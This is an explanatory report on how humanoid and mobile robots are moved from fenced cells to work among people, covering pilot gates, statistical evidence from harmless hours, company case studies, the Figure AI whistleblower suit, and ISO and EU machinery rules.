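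Many pilots have a supervisor with a stop button, but people are poor at watching for rare events. In experiments published in 1948, the British psychologist Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a moving pointer for occasional double jumps, and they missed more of them after the first half-hour. In a 2018 road test in Tempe, Arizona, an Uber car killed a pedestrian, and the US National Transportation Safety Board found that the safety driver had been looking at a phone.

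A slow robot also makes supervision look more effective than it will be at full speed. If a supervisor takes 1.5 seconds to notice a problem and press the button, the robot travels 38 centimetres at 0.25 metres per second and 1.5 metres at full speed. A team can measure the supervisor's response time by staging harmless faults at unannounced times.

### Work without barriers at the end of 2026

The robot industry distinguishes two kinds of work without a fence, as Melonee Wise, then chief product officer of Agility Robotics, explained (Tech Briefs, 2025). In collaborative work, a person and a robot may touch the same object at the same time. In cooperative work, they share a space but do not handle the same things. Wise said in 2025 that there were no cooperatively safe humanoids.

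Wise also explained why humanoid developers cannot simply copy the safety methods of wheeled warehouse robots. Those robots stay safe by avoiding everything, but a humanoid has to touch things to do its job. The tote-carrying robot has to reach towards a tote but stop if someone's hand is on it, so its detector has to tell a hand from a tote at close range.

Agility unveiled Digit 5 in September 2026. According to Claims Journal, the robot warns people with lights and sounds before it moves, and it can lift about 50 pounds (23 kilograms), up from 35. In *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear*, Tangermann (2026) quotes the company as saying that the robot avoids people, stops or sits down. Agility's chief technology officer, Pras Velagapudi, said the response depends on what kind of human presence the robot detects.

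Sitting down lets the robot lose power without falling, but it takes time and floor space. If it took two seconds, a person walking at 1.6 metres per second would cover 3.2 metres, so the robot would have to detect that person from farther away. Because Digit 5 has several responses, a pilot also has to test each of them and the choice between them.

Digit 5's safety case is unfinished. NVIDIA says Agility is using an NVIDIA laboratory to inspect the robot's safety software and AI before an outside body certifies the final system. The outside certification is important because the system NVIDIA is inspecting runs on NVIDIA's own computer. Until Digit 5 ships, which Koetsier expects in 2027, the case that it can work safely without barriers rests on its design and Agility's own tests.

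Other developers are at a similar stage. Robotics & Automation News' *Interview with Generative Bionics CEO* (2026) describes Gene.01, an Italian humanoid with a skin that detects touch, pressure and nearby objects. Its maker plans to start testing it in a working shipyard in early 2027 and to launch it commercially between 2028 and 2030. The skin could help where cameras have no view, such as behind a tote, but a touch sensor that reacts only on contact cannot prevent the initial impact.

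### Slow all the time, or only near people

A fixed speed limit wastes time when nobody is nearby. The camera system from NVIDIA's forklift test can instead adjust a robot's speed when people come near. It also switches off some of the forklift's own safety restrictions while the cameras show an empty loading area.

This makes the robot more productive, but it makes the speed limit depend on detecting people. If the cameras miss a worker, the robot fails to avoid that worker and also moves at full speed. A fixed limit would still keep the robot slow in that case. NVIDIA's system checks for blocked cameras, poor lighting and unfamiliar images, and restores the vehicle's own safety functions when it finds them. These checks don't help when the software fails to detect a person in a clear image. A team can reduce this risk by keeping a fixed limit until it has measured how often the detector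 misses real workers.

### Pilots in homes

In its published plan, Agility Robotics moves from factories to restricted areas such as the back rooms of hospitals and shops, then to places open to the public and eventually to homes, with stronger evidence at each stage. This order suits the company's business, since it sells industrial robots, but it also makes sense as a testing sequence. A factory can train its workers and mark out lanes, while a home has pets, stairs, nobody in charge of safety, and children whose faces may be at the height of an adult's hand.

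Other companies have moved into homes sooner and rely on remote operators. When 1X opened orders for its humanoid NEO in October 2025, it said the robot would do some chores by itself. Owners could schedule a 1X employee to guide it remotely through chores it had not learned, and the robot would learn from these sessions.

Remote control makes an early home robot more useful but its results harder to interpret. If a robot completes 95 of 100 chores and an operator takes over during 40 of the 100, the policy completed at most 60 by itself, and the 40 probably included the hardest. A useful record therefore shows whether the policy or the operator was in control at every moment. Operators also add delays, and the robot needs a safe response if the connection fails while it is holding a glass or standing on a step.

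### Risks removed, left and created

A slow pilot greatly reduces the risk that the robot will first encounter an unexpected doorway, a reflective jacket or a crowded shift at full speed. It can also show whether workers understand the robot's signals. Rare failures remain a risk after the pilot, as do new failures that appear only at higher speed or around people who were not present during it.

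A slower pilot also puts people within reach of a robot that may still fall on them. At a quarter of its speed, the robot takes 80 seconds to walk a 20-metre aisle instead of 20, so more people meet it on each trip. A team may therefore get quite different results if it measures incidents per encounter rather than per trip.

Pilots also create privacy risks. A site camera system that records every worker's position and speed for safety can also show managers which workers walk slowly or take long breaks. In a home, the robot's cameras can film medicines, letters and people undressing, and a remote operator may be watching. 1X told *The Wall Street Journal* that operators would connect only with the owner's approval, owners could mark areas off-limits, and the software could blur people in the video. These controls protect the owner who sets them, but a guest or a child may not know that anyone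 is watching.

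## How do firms decide when to advance?

Robot makers readily publish the order of their test steps and how much work their robots have done, but almost nothing about the decision points between steps, called gates, or the results that would make them hold a robot back. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, describes its decisions in much more detail but also leaves out most of the numbers.

### What a good gate contains

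A team should set its criteria before the trials begin, because otherwise it can choose a threshold that the robot already meets. A team that meant to require 99% success but measured 97% will usually find reasons why 97% is enough, and nobody can then tell whether it advanced the robot for those reasons or to meet a deadline.

Each criterion should also be tied to a named hazard. When a robot succeeds 99% of the time, the failures could be totes left crooked on the conveyor or totes dropped from shoulder height. Combined scores can hide the same difference, as Kolhar (2026) explains in *We know how to build smarter robots*. In failure mode and effects analysis, a common method, engineers rate each possible failure from 1 to 10 for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection, then multiply the three ratings. A catastrophic failure that is rare and easy to detect (10 × 1 × 1) therefore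 gets the same score as a minor one that is rare and hard to detect (1 × 1 × 10). Kolhar, who tests robots at the humanoid maker Figure AI but writes in a personal capacity, wants developers to define adequate test coverage before they deploy a learning robot.

For the tote-carrying robot, the gate between the fenced cell and the slow pilot might look like this, with illustrative numbers:

| Hazard | Evidence | Needed to advance | Reason to go back |
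|---|---|---|---|
| Robot falls on a worker | Fenced runs with full totes and frequent stops | No fall in 3,000 hours | Any fall with a person within 3 metres |
| Robot overlooks a worker | Staged approaches by staff behind a transparent barrier, some kneeling or half hidden | No miss in 300 approaches | Any miss |
| Robot stops too late | Stops at pilot speed with a full tote and worn soles | All 60 stops within the planned distance | Any longer stop |
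| Tote lands on someone's foot | Fenced runs with damaged and badly packed totes | At most one drop in 5,000 carries | Two drops in a week |

These criteria still require judgement. With no misses in 300 approaches, the 95% upper bound on the miss rate is about 1%, and the team has to decide whether that is good enough for a robot running at a quarter of its final speed. Agreeing on the last column beforehand avoids an argument after a failure. If the agreement is that one overlooked worker ends the pilot, the site manager can't propose waiting to see whether it happens again.

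Someone also needs the authority to refuse to move a robot to the next stage. That person should not report to the manager who promised the customer a start date, and should be able to stop a pilot without first proving that the robot is dangerous. In a factory, the decision to advance usually involves two firms, because the maker knows the robot while the customer knows the workers, the aisles and the shift plan. Either firm should be able to block it.

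### Performance criteria and safety criteria

Cycle time, uptime and placement accuracy help a customer judge whether a robot is worth its price. Safety criteria cover undetected people, stopping distances, unwanted contacts, falls and near misses. Safety and performance can conflict. If engineers make a human detector more sensitive, it misses fewer people, but it also mistakes objects such as a coat on a hook for people more often, and the extra stops reduce uptime.

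A performance target can discourage caution. Figure AI's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* lists three measures for a robot that loaded sheet metal for welding. Each cycle had to take no more than 84 seconds, all three parts had to be in place in more than 99% of cycles, and the goal for interventions was zero per shift. Figure counts an intervention whenever a person has to pause or reset the robot, so a worker who pauses it because a colleague has stepped too close causes the shift to miss its target. A firm can avoid this by counting precautionary stops separately from failures.

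The targets also differ greatly in difficulty. A ten-hour shift fits about 428 cycles, so a robot can make four bad loads per shift and still succeed more than 99% of the time. To complete 95% of shifts without an intervention, it could need help only about once in 8,400 cycles.

### Agility's customer programme

Agility Robotics' *Agility’s Humanoid Deployment Process* describes how the company brings its humanoid robot, Digit, into a warehouse or factory. Agility first checks whether the job suits a humanoid, and sometimes recommends a wheeled robot or a fixed arm instead. The programme that follows has three phases.

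In the opening phase, Agility and the customer agree on what counts as a "win". They also work through the details of the job, such as the buttons Digit has to push, obstacles on its route and the weight and shape of the goods. Agility rebuilds these conditions in simulation and then physically at its own site. The physical tests produce data that the simulation could not, and engineers use it to refine the robot's work.

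Agility's engineers then take Digit to the customer's site and cordon off an area away from live production. They connect the robots to the network and the fleet software, map the area and assign the work. Agility admits that new automation never runs smoothly at first, so its engineers stay to adjust Digit to the building's quirks. They also train a team of the customer's staff.

In the last phase, Digit joins the production line, and the firms measure uptime, throughput, reliability and operational impact. By the end, the customer has 90 days of data on its return on investment and can decide whether to subscribe to more robots.

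The order of the phases is sound, since engineers encounter most surprises before a fault can hold up production. The programme also sets one criterion beforehand, the customer's definition of a win. But that definition and the measures Agility lists for the 90 days are all business criteria, and none of them includes near misses or harm to people.

Safety instead depends on keeping people away from the robot. Digit stays in its cell even during the production phase, and recognised test laboratories have inspected such cells. The customer therefore learns a lot about the robot's value in those 90 days, but very little about whether it could work safely without barriers.

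In testimony to a US Senate subcommittee, Agility's chairman argued that robot makers owe the public "a solid safety argument backed by data" (Shelton, 2026). Agility may have internal thresholds for such an argument, but its description of the programme gives none.

### Staged deployments at BMW and Schaeffler

BMW Group first tried the humanoid Figure 02 at its car factory in Spartanburg, South Carolina, in 2024, and the robot later returned for a longer deployment. According to Fortune (2025), it practised picking up and placing parts only outside production hours until March 2025, when a single robot began doing the same task during live production. Few published test sequences mention restricting a robot to non-production hours. The restriction is useful because the robot handles real parts in the real building, but a mistake doesn't stop the line and fewer people are likely to be around.

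Figure's public statements made its robot seem at least one gate further along than it was. In February 2025 its chief executive, Brett Adcock, wrote that a "fleet" of robots was performing end-to-end operations for BMW. BMW's spokesperson told Fortune that only one Figure robot worked at the factory at a time, and that it was still practising outside production hours.

The final results are also hard to interpret. Figure AI reports more than 1,250 hours of operation and more than 90,000 loaded parts, but not how the robot performed against its three targets. At three parts per load, that is about 30,000 loads, or one every 150 seconds on average, compared with a target of 84 seconds. The hours may include time spent waiting for the line, so this doesn't prove that the robot was too slow. Figure says the forearm was the most frequent hardware failure, but doesn't say how many interventions,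 falls or near misses there were.

In February 2026, BMW Group announced that the pilot had confirmed that humanoids can safely perform precise, repetitive work. In the announcement, BMW didn't say how close people came to the robot or how often it had to stop for them. Even if workers had been within reach for all 1,250 hours and nobody had been hurt, the record would support only the claim that the robot harms someone less than about once every 420 hours. Automotive Manufacturing Solutions' *Retooling & Maintenance at BMW* reports that the Spartanburg factory's next deployment will also use a different robot, Figure 03, for a different job, sorting parts into sequence for the line.

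BMW's procedure for choosing robots has four steps. The first is a theoretical assessment, and the second is laboratory testing at the manufacturer's site with real tasks from BMW's factories. If the laboratory tests succeed, the robot goes to a factory for a test deployment and then a pilot. BMW judges candidates by "defined maturity and industrialisation criteria", which it has not published. At its Leipzig factory, the candidate was AEON, a wheeled humanoid made by Hexagon. After laboratory tests and a first test deployment in December 2025, BMW scheduled a second deployment from April 2026, before a pilot in the summer. The second test deployment is a good sign, although BMW doesn't explain what the first had left unresolved.

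The British company Humanoid and the German parts maker Schaeffler have set fixed periods for their first phases. Robotics and Automation News reports that work at Schaeffler's factory in Schweinfurt will begin with three months of demonstrations and integration tests. The firms will then have three months to show that the robots can run stably and continuously at close to full production scale. The plan continues at a second factory, where robots will handle boxes in live production. Before the first phase started, the two firms signed a binding agreement that aims for at least 1,000 wheeled robots by 2032. Fixed dates need not weaken the gates between phases if the contract lets either firm extend a phase or withdraw, but the public account mentions no such conditions.

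### Waymo's twelve criteria

Driving is a more mature field, but Waymo acknowledges in *Safe to deploy* (2025) that the industry has no agreed way to show that a driverless car is ready. Waymo has published its own method in *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025), which describes twelve criteria that the company applies to every new release.

Six of the criteria deal mainly with whether engineers have completed their work. They cover hazard analysis, cybersecurity, requirements verification, bug handling, tracking of open risks and monitoring of cars in service. The other six deal with how the car drives. Waymo tests whether the car avoids collisions that other road users provoke, and compares the result with a reference model of driving behaviour. It predicts collisions per million miles at each severity level and compares these rates with those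 of human drivers. It also examines compliance with traffic rules, behaviour near pedestrians and cyclists, situations that could cause severe injuries, and improper stops.

The criterion for improper stops would suit robots well, because a firm that counts every stop as safe would miss the dangerous ones. A car that stops on a fast road may cause a crash, and a robot that stops in front of a fire exit or halfway across a forklift lane is also dangerous.

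The expert responsible for each method reports its results. A committee of senior leaders weighs the reports and drafts a recommendation, and a Safety Board decides whether to advance. The same people set and approve the targets before each evaluation begins, so nobody can quietly lower them after seeing the results. A separate team documents the process and challenges its assumptions.

Approval also comes with conditions. The Safety Board can exclude driving in dense fog, introduce the release to part of the fleet first, cap total mileage and divide it among cities. After launch, Waymo can suspend all or part of the service. A robot maker could cap robot-hours in the same way. If its evidence supports a harm rate of at most one in 20,000 hours, and it accepts at most a 10% chance of any harm before the next review, it could allow about 2,100 robot-hours until then.

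The system still requires outsiders to trust Waymo. Favarò and colleagues, who all work there, give no numerical targets and argue that industry and regulators must first agree on what to measure. No criterion formally outranks the others, and a single failing indicator seldom decides the outcome, though single events have blocked deployments. This lets experts weigh unusual evidence, but outsiders can't tell how bad a result would have to be to stop a deployment.

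Robot makers also can't compare their robots with a human baseline, one of Waymo's main tools, because nobody has a record of how often human workers injure each other per million totes carried. They could still publish a list of hazards, a maximum rate of harm and the results that would send a robot back to an earlier stage, but the public accounts from Agility, Figure, BMW and Schaeffler contain none of these. Firms may fear that publishing a threshold would help competitors or an injured worker's lawyer. Without a published threshold, customers can check that a robot passed a gate, but they can't check what it had to do to pass.

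### How far harmless hours go

Suppose five robots work among people for 16 hours a day during a 90-day pilot, a total of 7,200 hours, and nobody gets hurt. If harm occurs at random at a constant rate $\lambda$, the chance of seeing none in $T$ hours is $e^{-\lambda T}$. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

$$\lambda_{95} = \frac{-\ln 0.05}{T} \approx \frac{3}{T}.$$

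For 7,200 hours, this comes to about one harmful event in 2,400 hours. Robots with exactly that rate would cause an average of three harmful events in a pilot of this length, but one pilot in twenty would have none.

To support a claim of fewer than one harmful event per 100,000 hours, a firm would need about 300,000 hours without one. Five robots would take more than ten years to collect them, while 100 robots would take about six months. That 300,000-hour total is more than four times the 65,000 hours that GeekWire reports for all Digit robots combined. A single harmful event would raise the requirement to about 474,000 hours.

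The acceptable rate also depends on the size of the fleet. Eight hundred robots that work 16 hours a day for 250 days a year run for 3.2 million hours. At one event in 2,400 hours they would harm someone about 1,300 times a year, and at one in 100,000 hours about 32 times. The real rate may be far below the upper bound of one in 2,400, but a firm that expands from five robots to 800 after one pilot in which nobody was harmed has no statistical evidence to rule that rate out. The firm also has to define harm before the pilot, because its decision should depend on whether the events are bruises or skull fractures.

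### Why fenced hours don't count

The calculation works only for hours in which the robot could have hurt someone. The rate of harm is the number of encounters with people per hour times the chance that an encounter causes harm. A fenced cell has almost no encounters, so harmless hours there add almost nothing to the total.

Testing behind a fence can supply one part of an injury estimate, the rate of falls. Suppose a robot falls once in 1,000 hours behind the fence. If someone in a shared aisle would be close enough to be hit 5% of the time, and half the falls at those times would cause injury, the estimate is one injury in 40,000 hours. The last two numbers have to come from data about real workers. The multiplication also assumes that people nearby don't make a fall more likely, which is doubtful because people make a robot stop, turn and step aside.

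### Passing at the tenth attempt

Retries can weaken a strict gate. A robot that fails 14% of the time has only a 5% chance of passing 20 trials in a row. If the team repeats the test without changing anything important, the robot has a 40% chance of passing within ten attempts, and the passing run will look the same as one from a good robot.

A team can legitimately repair a robot and test it again, but it has to restart the count from zero and should report every attempt. A team that plans for up to three attempts would need 28 faultless trials instead of 20 to keep the overall chance of a false pass at 5%. Ending a pilot on the day the success rate reaches its target, or later reclassifying failures as set-up problems, distorts the results in a similar way.

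A single perfect run is therefore hard to judge without knowing how many runs were attempted. People's Daily's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026) reports a trial in which the G2 robot, according to its maker, completed 2,283 tasks in eight hours without an error. That result alone is compatible with an average of one error every 2.7 hours. If it was the best day of a longer trial, it is even weaker evidence of reliability.

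### When early safe operation justifies more

Few firms can wait for 300,000 hours, so they start small and expand if nothing goes wrong. The reliability researchers Peter Bishop, Andrey Povyakalo and Lorenzo Strigini formalised this reasoning for driverless cars. A simplified version starts with a team that has some confidence $\theta$, before the pilot, that its robot cannot cause a certain kind of harm at all. That confidence has to come from other evidence, such as the design of the stop system and tests of it. If the team is wrong, harm occurs at an unknown rate $\lambda$. After $t$ harmless hours, the probability that the next $s$ hours will also be harmless is

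$$P = \frac{\theta + (1-\theta)\,e^{-\lambda(t+s)}}{\theta + (1-\theta)\,e^{-\lambda t}}.$$

Since nobody knows $\lambda$, the team assumes the value that makes $P$ smallest. A very high rate would almost certainly have caused harm already, and a very low one is unlikely to cause any soon, so the worst case lies in between. For two consecutive pilots of 7,200 hours each, the worst-case rate is about one event per 10,000 hours.

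| Planned operation | Highest chance of harm if θ is 90% | Highest chance of harm if θ is 50% |
|---|---|---|
| First pilot, with no record | 10% | 50% |
| 720 hours after 7,200 harmless ones | 0.4% | 2.6% |
| 7,200 hours after 7,200 harmless ones | 2.6% | 17% |
| 72,000 hours after 7,200 harmless ones | 7.3% | 40% |

The argument therefore supports expanding in steps that are small compared with the record so far. Doubling the hours is much easier to defend than multiplying them by ten. A pilot that causes no harm also helps far more than the simple upper bound suggests, if the team had good reasons for confidence at the start.

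That proviso is the weakest point, because the initial confidence can't come from the pilot. A team that claims 90% confidence when its evidence justifies 50% will underestimate the risk by several times. Confidence that harm is impossible is also hard to justify for a robot that can fall. If the team is confident only that the rate is below one in a million hours, the 72,000 hours in the last row could add as much as about 7 percentage points to the risk.

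The formula also assumes that future hours resemble past ones and that someone notices every harmful event. New sites, untrained visitors, a higher speed or a retrained policy break the first assumption, and most expansions involve at least one of these. The argument also doesn't address fairness, since workers in the first pilot face the greatest uncertainty while later customers benefit from the record. This is a strong reason to set the tightest limits on speed and force at the beginning, when a wrong estimate would otherwise do the most damage.

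### Commercial pressure and the Figure lawsuit

A delay at a gate costs money. In financial plans filed for its stock-market listing, Agility projects about 800 units of Digit 5 in 2027 and a monthly charge of about $8,500 for each robot on subscription, according to The Robot Report. If all 800 were on subscription, holding them back for a month would postpone about $6.8 million in revenue. Early access starts only in mid-2027, so even 100 robots working 16 hours a day would not collect 300,000 hours among people before the end of that year. iConnect007 reports orders worth more than $300 million that depend on contractual milestones. The milestones could serve as gates if they include safety results, but their content isn't public.

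A lawsuit against Figure AI describes how such pressure may affect a firm. Robert Gruendel, the company's former head of product safety, sued in federal court in California on 21 November 2025 (Bloomberg Law, *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks*, 2025). He claims that Figure dismissed him in September, days after he made his most detailed safety complaints.

According to Newsio's *Figure AI sued by whistleblower* (2025), Gruendel warned executives that the robots could fracture a human skull, and that one had cut a quarter-inch-deep gash into a steel refrigerator door during a malfunction. He also presented a safety road map to two prospective investors, who then invested in the company. The complaint alleges that Figure "gutted" the road map the same month the funding round closed.

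Other allegations concern the reporting and safety controls that a gate depends on. DDG's *Safety of Humanoid Robots and Whistleblower Protections* (2025), a law firm's summary of the complaint, includes allegations that Figure had no formal system for reporting incidents and near misses, and that it removed a safety feature for aesthetic reasons without approval from the safety staff. A firm without incident records could hardly apply a rule for returning to an earlier stage, because nobody would know how often the rule had been triggered. Kalil (2025), in *‘Skull-Cracking Force’*, adds allegations that Figure dropped plans to certify its emergency stop and that employees stood close to robots without the required barriers.

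Figure denies all of this. A spokesperson told CNBC that the company had dismissed Gruendel for poor performance and would discredit his "falsehoods" in court. Gruendel maintains that he had received a raise and a good review a few weeks earlier, and that Figure told him he was being dismissed because of a change in business direction. These reports all date from late 2025, when no court had ruled on the allegations. Impact-test data, the two versions of the road map and the performance review could settle several of the allegations.

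If Gruendel's account is accurate, Figure had a senior safety engineer, but nobody outside its top management could hold up a release by refusing to approve it. Waymo's structure offers more protection because several people must approve any change to a target. But its Safety Board is also part of the company, and its members face the same commercial pressure as other employees.

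## What do standards and law require before the barriers come down?

EU machinery law and ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, specify how safe the installed machine has to be but let the firm choose most of the tests. Neither requires the firm to test a robot in simulation, on a tether, behind a fence and then slowly among people. ISO 10218 provides much of the detail for fixed arms. The equivalent standard for robots that have to balance is still a draft, so a firm that wants to remove the fence around a two-legged robot has to build much of the safety case itself.

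### Who can stop a deployment

| Party | How it can block the robot | Source of its power |
|---|---|---|
| Maker | Refuses to supply the robot for work without barriers | EU product law; in the US, mainly contracts and the risk of lawsuits |
| Integrator, the firm that fits the robot into a workplace | Refuses to hand over the installation | Contracts; also EU product law if it combines machines into one system |
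| Employer | Keeps the fence, or keeps staff away | Workplace safety law |
| Inspection body | Withholds a certificate | Law for a few kinds of product; otherwise a customer's demand |
| Regulator | Orders a recall, imposes a penalty or goes to court | Law |

In the United States, the employer is mainly responsible by law for keeping the workplace free of recognised serious hazards. The safety regulator, OSHA, doesn't approve robots before they start work and has no regulation specific to them. Its inspectors can cite a voluntary standard as evidence that a hazard was recognised. But if an employer refuses to shut down a dangerous machine, OSHA generally needs a court order to stop it at once.

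EU law applies earlier, before a machine is first used. The Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), replaces an older directive on 20 January 2027, and TÜV NORD's *Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* notes that the two will not overlap. The maker must assess and reduce the machine's risks, document the result, declare that the machine meets the Regulation's safety requirements, and then attach the CE mark. Importers must also supply only compliant machines, so a robot built in China or the US is not exempt.

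These duties also affect pilots, because the Regulation covers any commercial supply of a machine for use, even free of charge. A maker that lends a robot to a warehouse for three months would normally have to comply first. Machines specially designed for research and used temporarily in laboratories are exempt, so a developer's tethered trials may fall outside the Regulation, but a low-speed pilot on a customer's site probably doesn't.

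Standards are voluntary, but EU law gives firms a reason to follow them. If a machine is built to a harmonised standard, meaning one the EU has officially listed, the law presumes that it meets the requirements the standard covers. A firm that uses another method has to do more to prove that its machine meets them. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) notes that makers have to assess risks even where no harmonised standard exists, and should take the current state of science and technology into account.

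China may go further and make standards for humanoids compulsory. *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求* (周 and 张, 2026), a report for the state news agency Xinhua, describes a December 2026 consultation on plans for nine mandatory standards, including one on mechanical safety and one on electrical safety. The consultation is about whether to start these projects, so the requirements are still some way off.

### What ISO 10218 requires of an installed robot

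The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) revised both parts of ISO 10218 in 2025. Part 1 is for robot makers and treats the robot as an incomplete machine (ISO, 2025). An arm's dangers depend on its gripper, load and surroundings, which the maker may not know but the integrator does, and Part 2 is for the integrator. The US version, R15.06, adopts both parts, according to the industry association A3. The full document also covers the robot's use, according to The Robot Report.

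The integrator begins with a risk assessment of each task, including cleaning and clearing jams, to identify what could hurt someone and estimate how likely and how severe the injury would be. The integrator then reduces the risk and repeats the assessment, because a new safeguard may create a new hazard, as when a fence can trap someone.

Part 2 also suggests how reliable each safety function should be. IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, by a member of ISO's robotics committee, explains that the previous edition required the same performance level for almost all of them. The new default is level d for the protective stop and the speed limit in manual mode, and the less demanding level c for the emergency stop. The lower level makes sense for the emergency stop because it is a backup, while the protective stop has to work every time someone opens the gate. An integrator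 can choose a different level but has to justify it with a more detailed risk assessment.

For work near people, Part 2 now includes an earlier specification for collaborative robots. An operator may guide the robot by hand, the robot may keep the separation distance described for slow pilots, or it may touch people within set limits. The limits cover pressure, which matters most for edges and corners, and force, which matters most for broad surfaces. The integrator must also distinguish between body parts that the robot can trap and those that are free to move away.

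The integrator must then verify and validate the installation. Verification checks each safeguard against its specification, for example by measuring whether the arm stops within the calculated time after someone opens the gate. Validation establishes whether the safeguards together make the actual job safe. The suitable methods listed in the 2011 edition were inspection, practical tests, measurement, observation during operation, and reviews of circuit diagrams, software and the risk assessment.

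ISO 10218 prescribes an order of work, from risk assessment to safeguards to checks, but no sequence of trials. It doesn't require hardware-in-the-loop tests, a set number of hours behind a fence or a slow pilot. Companies that run such trials decide for themselves when to move from one to the next. A company could complete them all and still fail validation because a worker can reach over the fence.

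This approach suits a robot that stays in one place. At an industry forum in 2026, Agility's technology chief, Pras Velagapudi, said that the safety of a humanoid that moves between workstations can't be worked out separately for each station (OEM Magazine's *Live from the Humanoid Robot Forum Day One* (2026)). So more of the safety system has to be on the robot, and someone has to check it on the routes between stations as well as at the stations.

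### The gap for robots that have to balance

Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision* notes that rules written for fixed arms don't suit a humanoid, which can fall when it loses power. ISO 10218's protective stop must end all hazardous movement that the protective devices control. The movements that keep a two-legged robot upright may be hazardous to someone beside its legs, but stopping them may be more dangerous because the robot could fall.

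The Machinery Regulation creates a similar difficulty by requiring that machines be stable enough not to fall over and that a power failure not lead to a hazardous situation. A robot can sit down before its battery runs out, but a blown fuse or broken cable can cut power without warning. Without a fence, the maker would need some other protection against the resulting fall, such as joints that lock or lower the robot slowly when power is lost, or a rule that people stay beyond falling distance.

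If the state of the art does not allow a machine to meet every objective fully, the Regulation requires it to come as close as possible. This could allow a two-legged robot, though people may dispute whether it comes close enough.

Older standards leave gaps. According to the proposal for a new standard, published by ISO, the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes robots that actively balance. ISO 10218 doesn't cover the risks of a robot moving around, and ISO 13482, for service robots, doesn't cover industrial sites.

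The proposed standard is ISO 25785-1, for industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay upright. In June 2026, ISO listed it as a committee draft at stage 30.20, which means the committee's members had begun to comment on it. A wider consultation and vote normally follow before publication. *Safety requirements for industrial mobile robots with actively controlled stability*, a project page from the German standards body DIN, shows that work to adopt ISO 25785-1 as a European standard began in January 2026. After publication, the EU would still have to list it before it became a harmonised standard.

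The draft's scope leaves out several situations that matter for staged testing:

- It applies only to workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access, so it wouldn't cover a shop floor or a home.
- It excludes robots whose speed and direction are solely under an operator's control, so the same humanoid could be outside its scope while someone steers it and inside once it walks by itself.
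- It covers the robot alone. A separate Part 2 on installing such robots in a workplace has yet to be developed.

The last omission matters most for removing barriers. Part 1 could specify how a robot should stop, but the safe width of an aisle also depends on the floor, the loads and the people who use it.

In the United States, A3 is preparing a technical report on the same kind of robot, ANSI/A3 TR R15.108. Before launching Digit 5 in September 2026, Agility Robotics said both this report and ISO 25785-1 were still being written. A technical report normally offers guidance rather than requirements, so even a finished R15.108 would give an inspector less to enforce than a standard. The related R15.08 series for industrial mobile robots is further along. ANSI (2026), the US standards institute, lists a part for users that covers assessing risk and managing changes to the robot and its surroundings.

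Agility is helping to write both documents for balancing robots. Few others have its experience, but it also has an interest in requirements that Digit can meet. Committees reduce this problem by requiring broad agreement among their members, although a committee made up largely of manufacturers may still share that interest.

The final draft of the revised ISO 13482, which covers service robots outside industry, was in ISO's approval phase in June 2026. The revision may help makers of home and shop robots sooner than ISO 25785-1 does, but it covers service robots in general and isn't specific to those that balance.

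### What the laboratories inspected

Agility Robotics reports that work cells containing Digit have passed field inspections by Nationally Recognized Testing Laboratories. These are mostly private organisations that OSHA recognises as competent to test and certify certain products, especially electrical equipment. OSHA's recognition of a laboratory doesn't mean OSHA has approved the robot.

In a field inspection, engineers examine equipment where it is installed. This is useful for a robot cell because the gate can be badly wired even if the robot is sound. Agility's account indicates that the inspected cells met the requirements the laboratories applied. It doesn't name the laboratories, the standards or the sites, so outsiders can't tell whether the inspectors tested only the electrical equipment or also measured how quickly Digit stopped.

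Even a thorough inspection would provide little evidence of how safe Digit is outside the cell, because a cell can pass even if the robot inside sometimes falls or would fail to detect a worker. The inspection also covers only the robot generation in the cell, not Digit 5.

Agility suggests that customers mention the inspections to reassure staff about working "alongside something as novel as a humanoid". That is reasonable if a barrier separates the staff from the robot, but the inspections provide almost no evidence that the barrier can be safely removed.

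### When machine learning performs the safety function

The Machinery Regulation lets makers assess most machines themselves, but an outside body must assess six higher-risk categories, according to the European Parliament. Two of these cover systems with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches ensuring safety functions", one for safety components sold separately and the other for machines with such systems built in. When the system is built in, the outside body assesses only that system, so it might examine a robot's human detector but not the policy it uses to carry totes.

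The line between safety functions and other functions is less clear in a robot that balances. The Regulation defines a safety function as one that carries out a protective measure and whose failure could increase the risk. A policy that only controls walking to a shelf doesn't fit this definition well. But if the robot relies on a learned policy to sit down before the safety controller cuts the power, that policy is part of the stop, and an assessor could reasonably treat it as a safety function. A maker could avoid the question by using a hand-written controller for stopping, if that controller can take over in any posture.

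It is also unclear which networks count as self-evolving, because the Regulation doesn't define the term. Most robots use a network whose weights no longer change after training. Intertek (2025) argues that such a network can still be covered if it was designed to adapt its behaviour based on what it learned in training. Intertek sells certification services, so it would benefit from this broad reading. But the reading also fits the purpose of the rule, because a network can fail to detect a person whether or not its weights still change.

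The European Commission is still preparing its guide to the Regulation. IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* reported in November 2026 that the editorial group had not fully approved the draft on AI safety functions and that the text on autonomous mobile machines was also unfinished. The guide won't be legally binding, so a maker planning a launch in early 2027 would be wise to agree with an assessor beforehand on how to interpret the Regulation.

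The Regulation adds requirements for self-evolving control systems with some autonomy. The system must not make the machine act outside its defined task and movement space. If software performs a safety function, the system must record data about its safety decisions, and the maker must ensure this data is kept for a year. People must be able to correct the machine at all times, and learning must not change its settings in a way that could create danger. The movement-space rule means a policy can't be the only thing keeping the warehouse robot out of the canteen.

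### The 2026 amendment

Until July 2026, AI safety systems in machines were due to come under both the EU's Machinery Regulation and the high-risk rules of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. A law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI changed that, and most of the AI Act's high-risk rules will no longer apply directly to machinery. The Council of the EU (2026) gives possible overlap between the Machinery Regulation and the AI Act as a reason for the change.

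The Commission instead has to add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation. These must apply by 2 August 2028, under the amendment reproduced in *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*. Until standards for AI exist under the Machinery Regulation, makers can use those developed under the AI Act. In *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), the French occupational-risk organisation EUROGIP stresses that the Regulation's existing safety requirements apply in full in the meantime.

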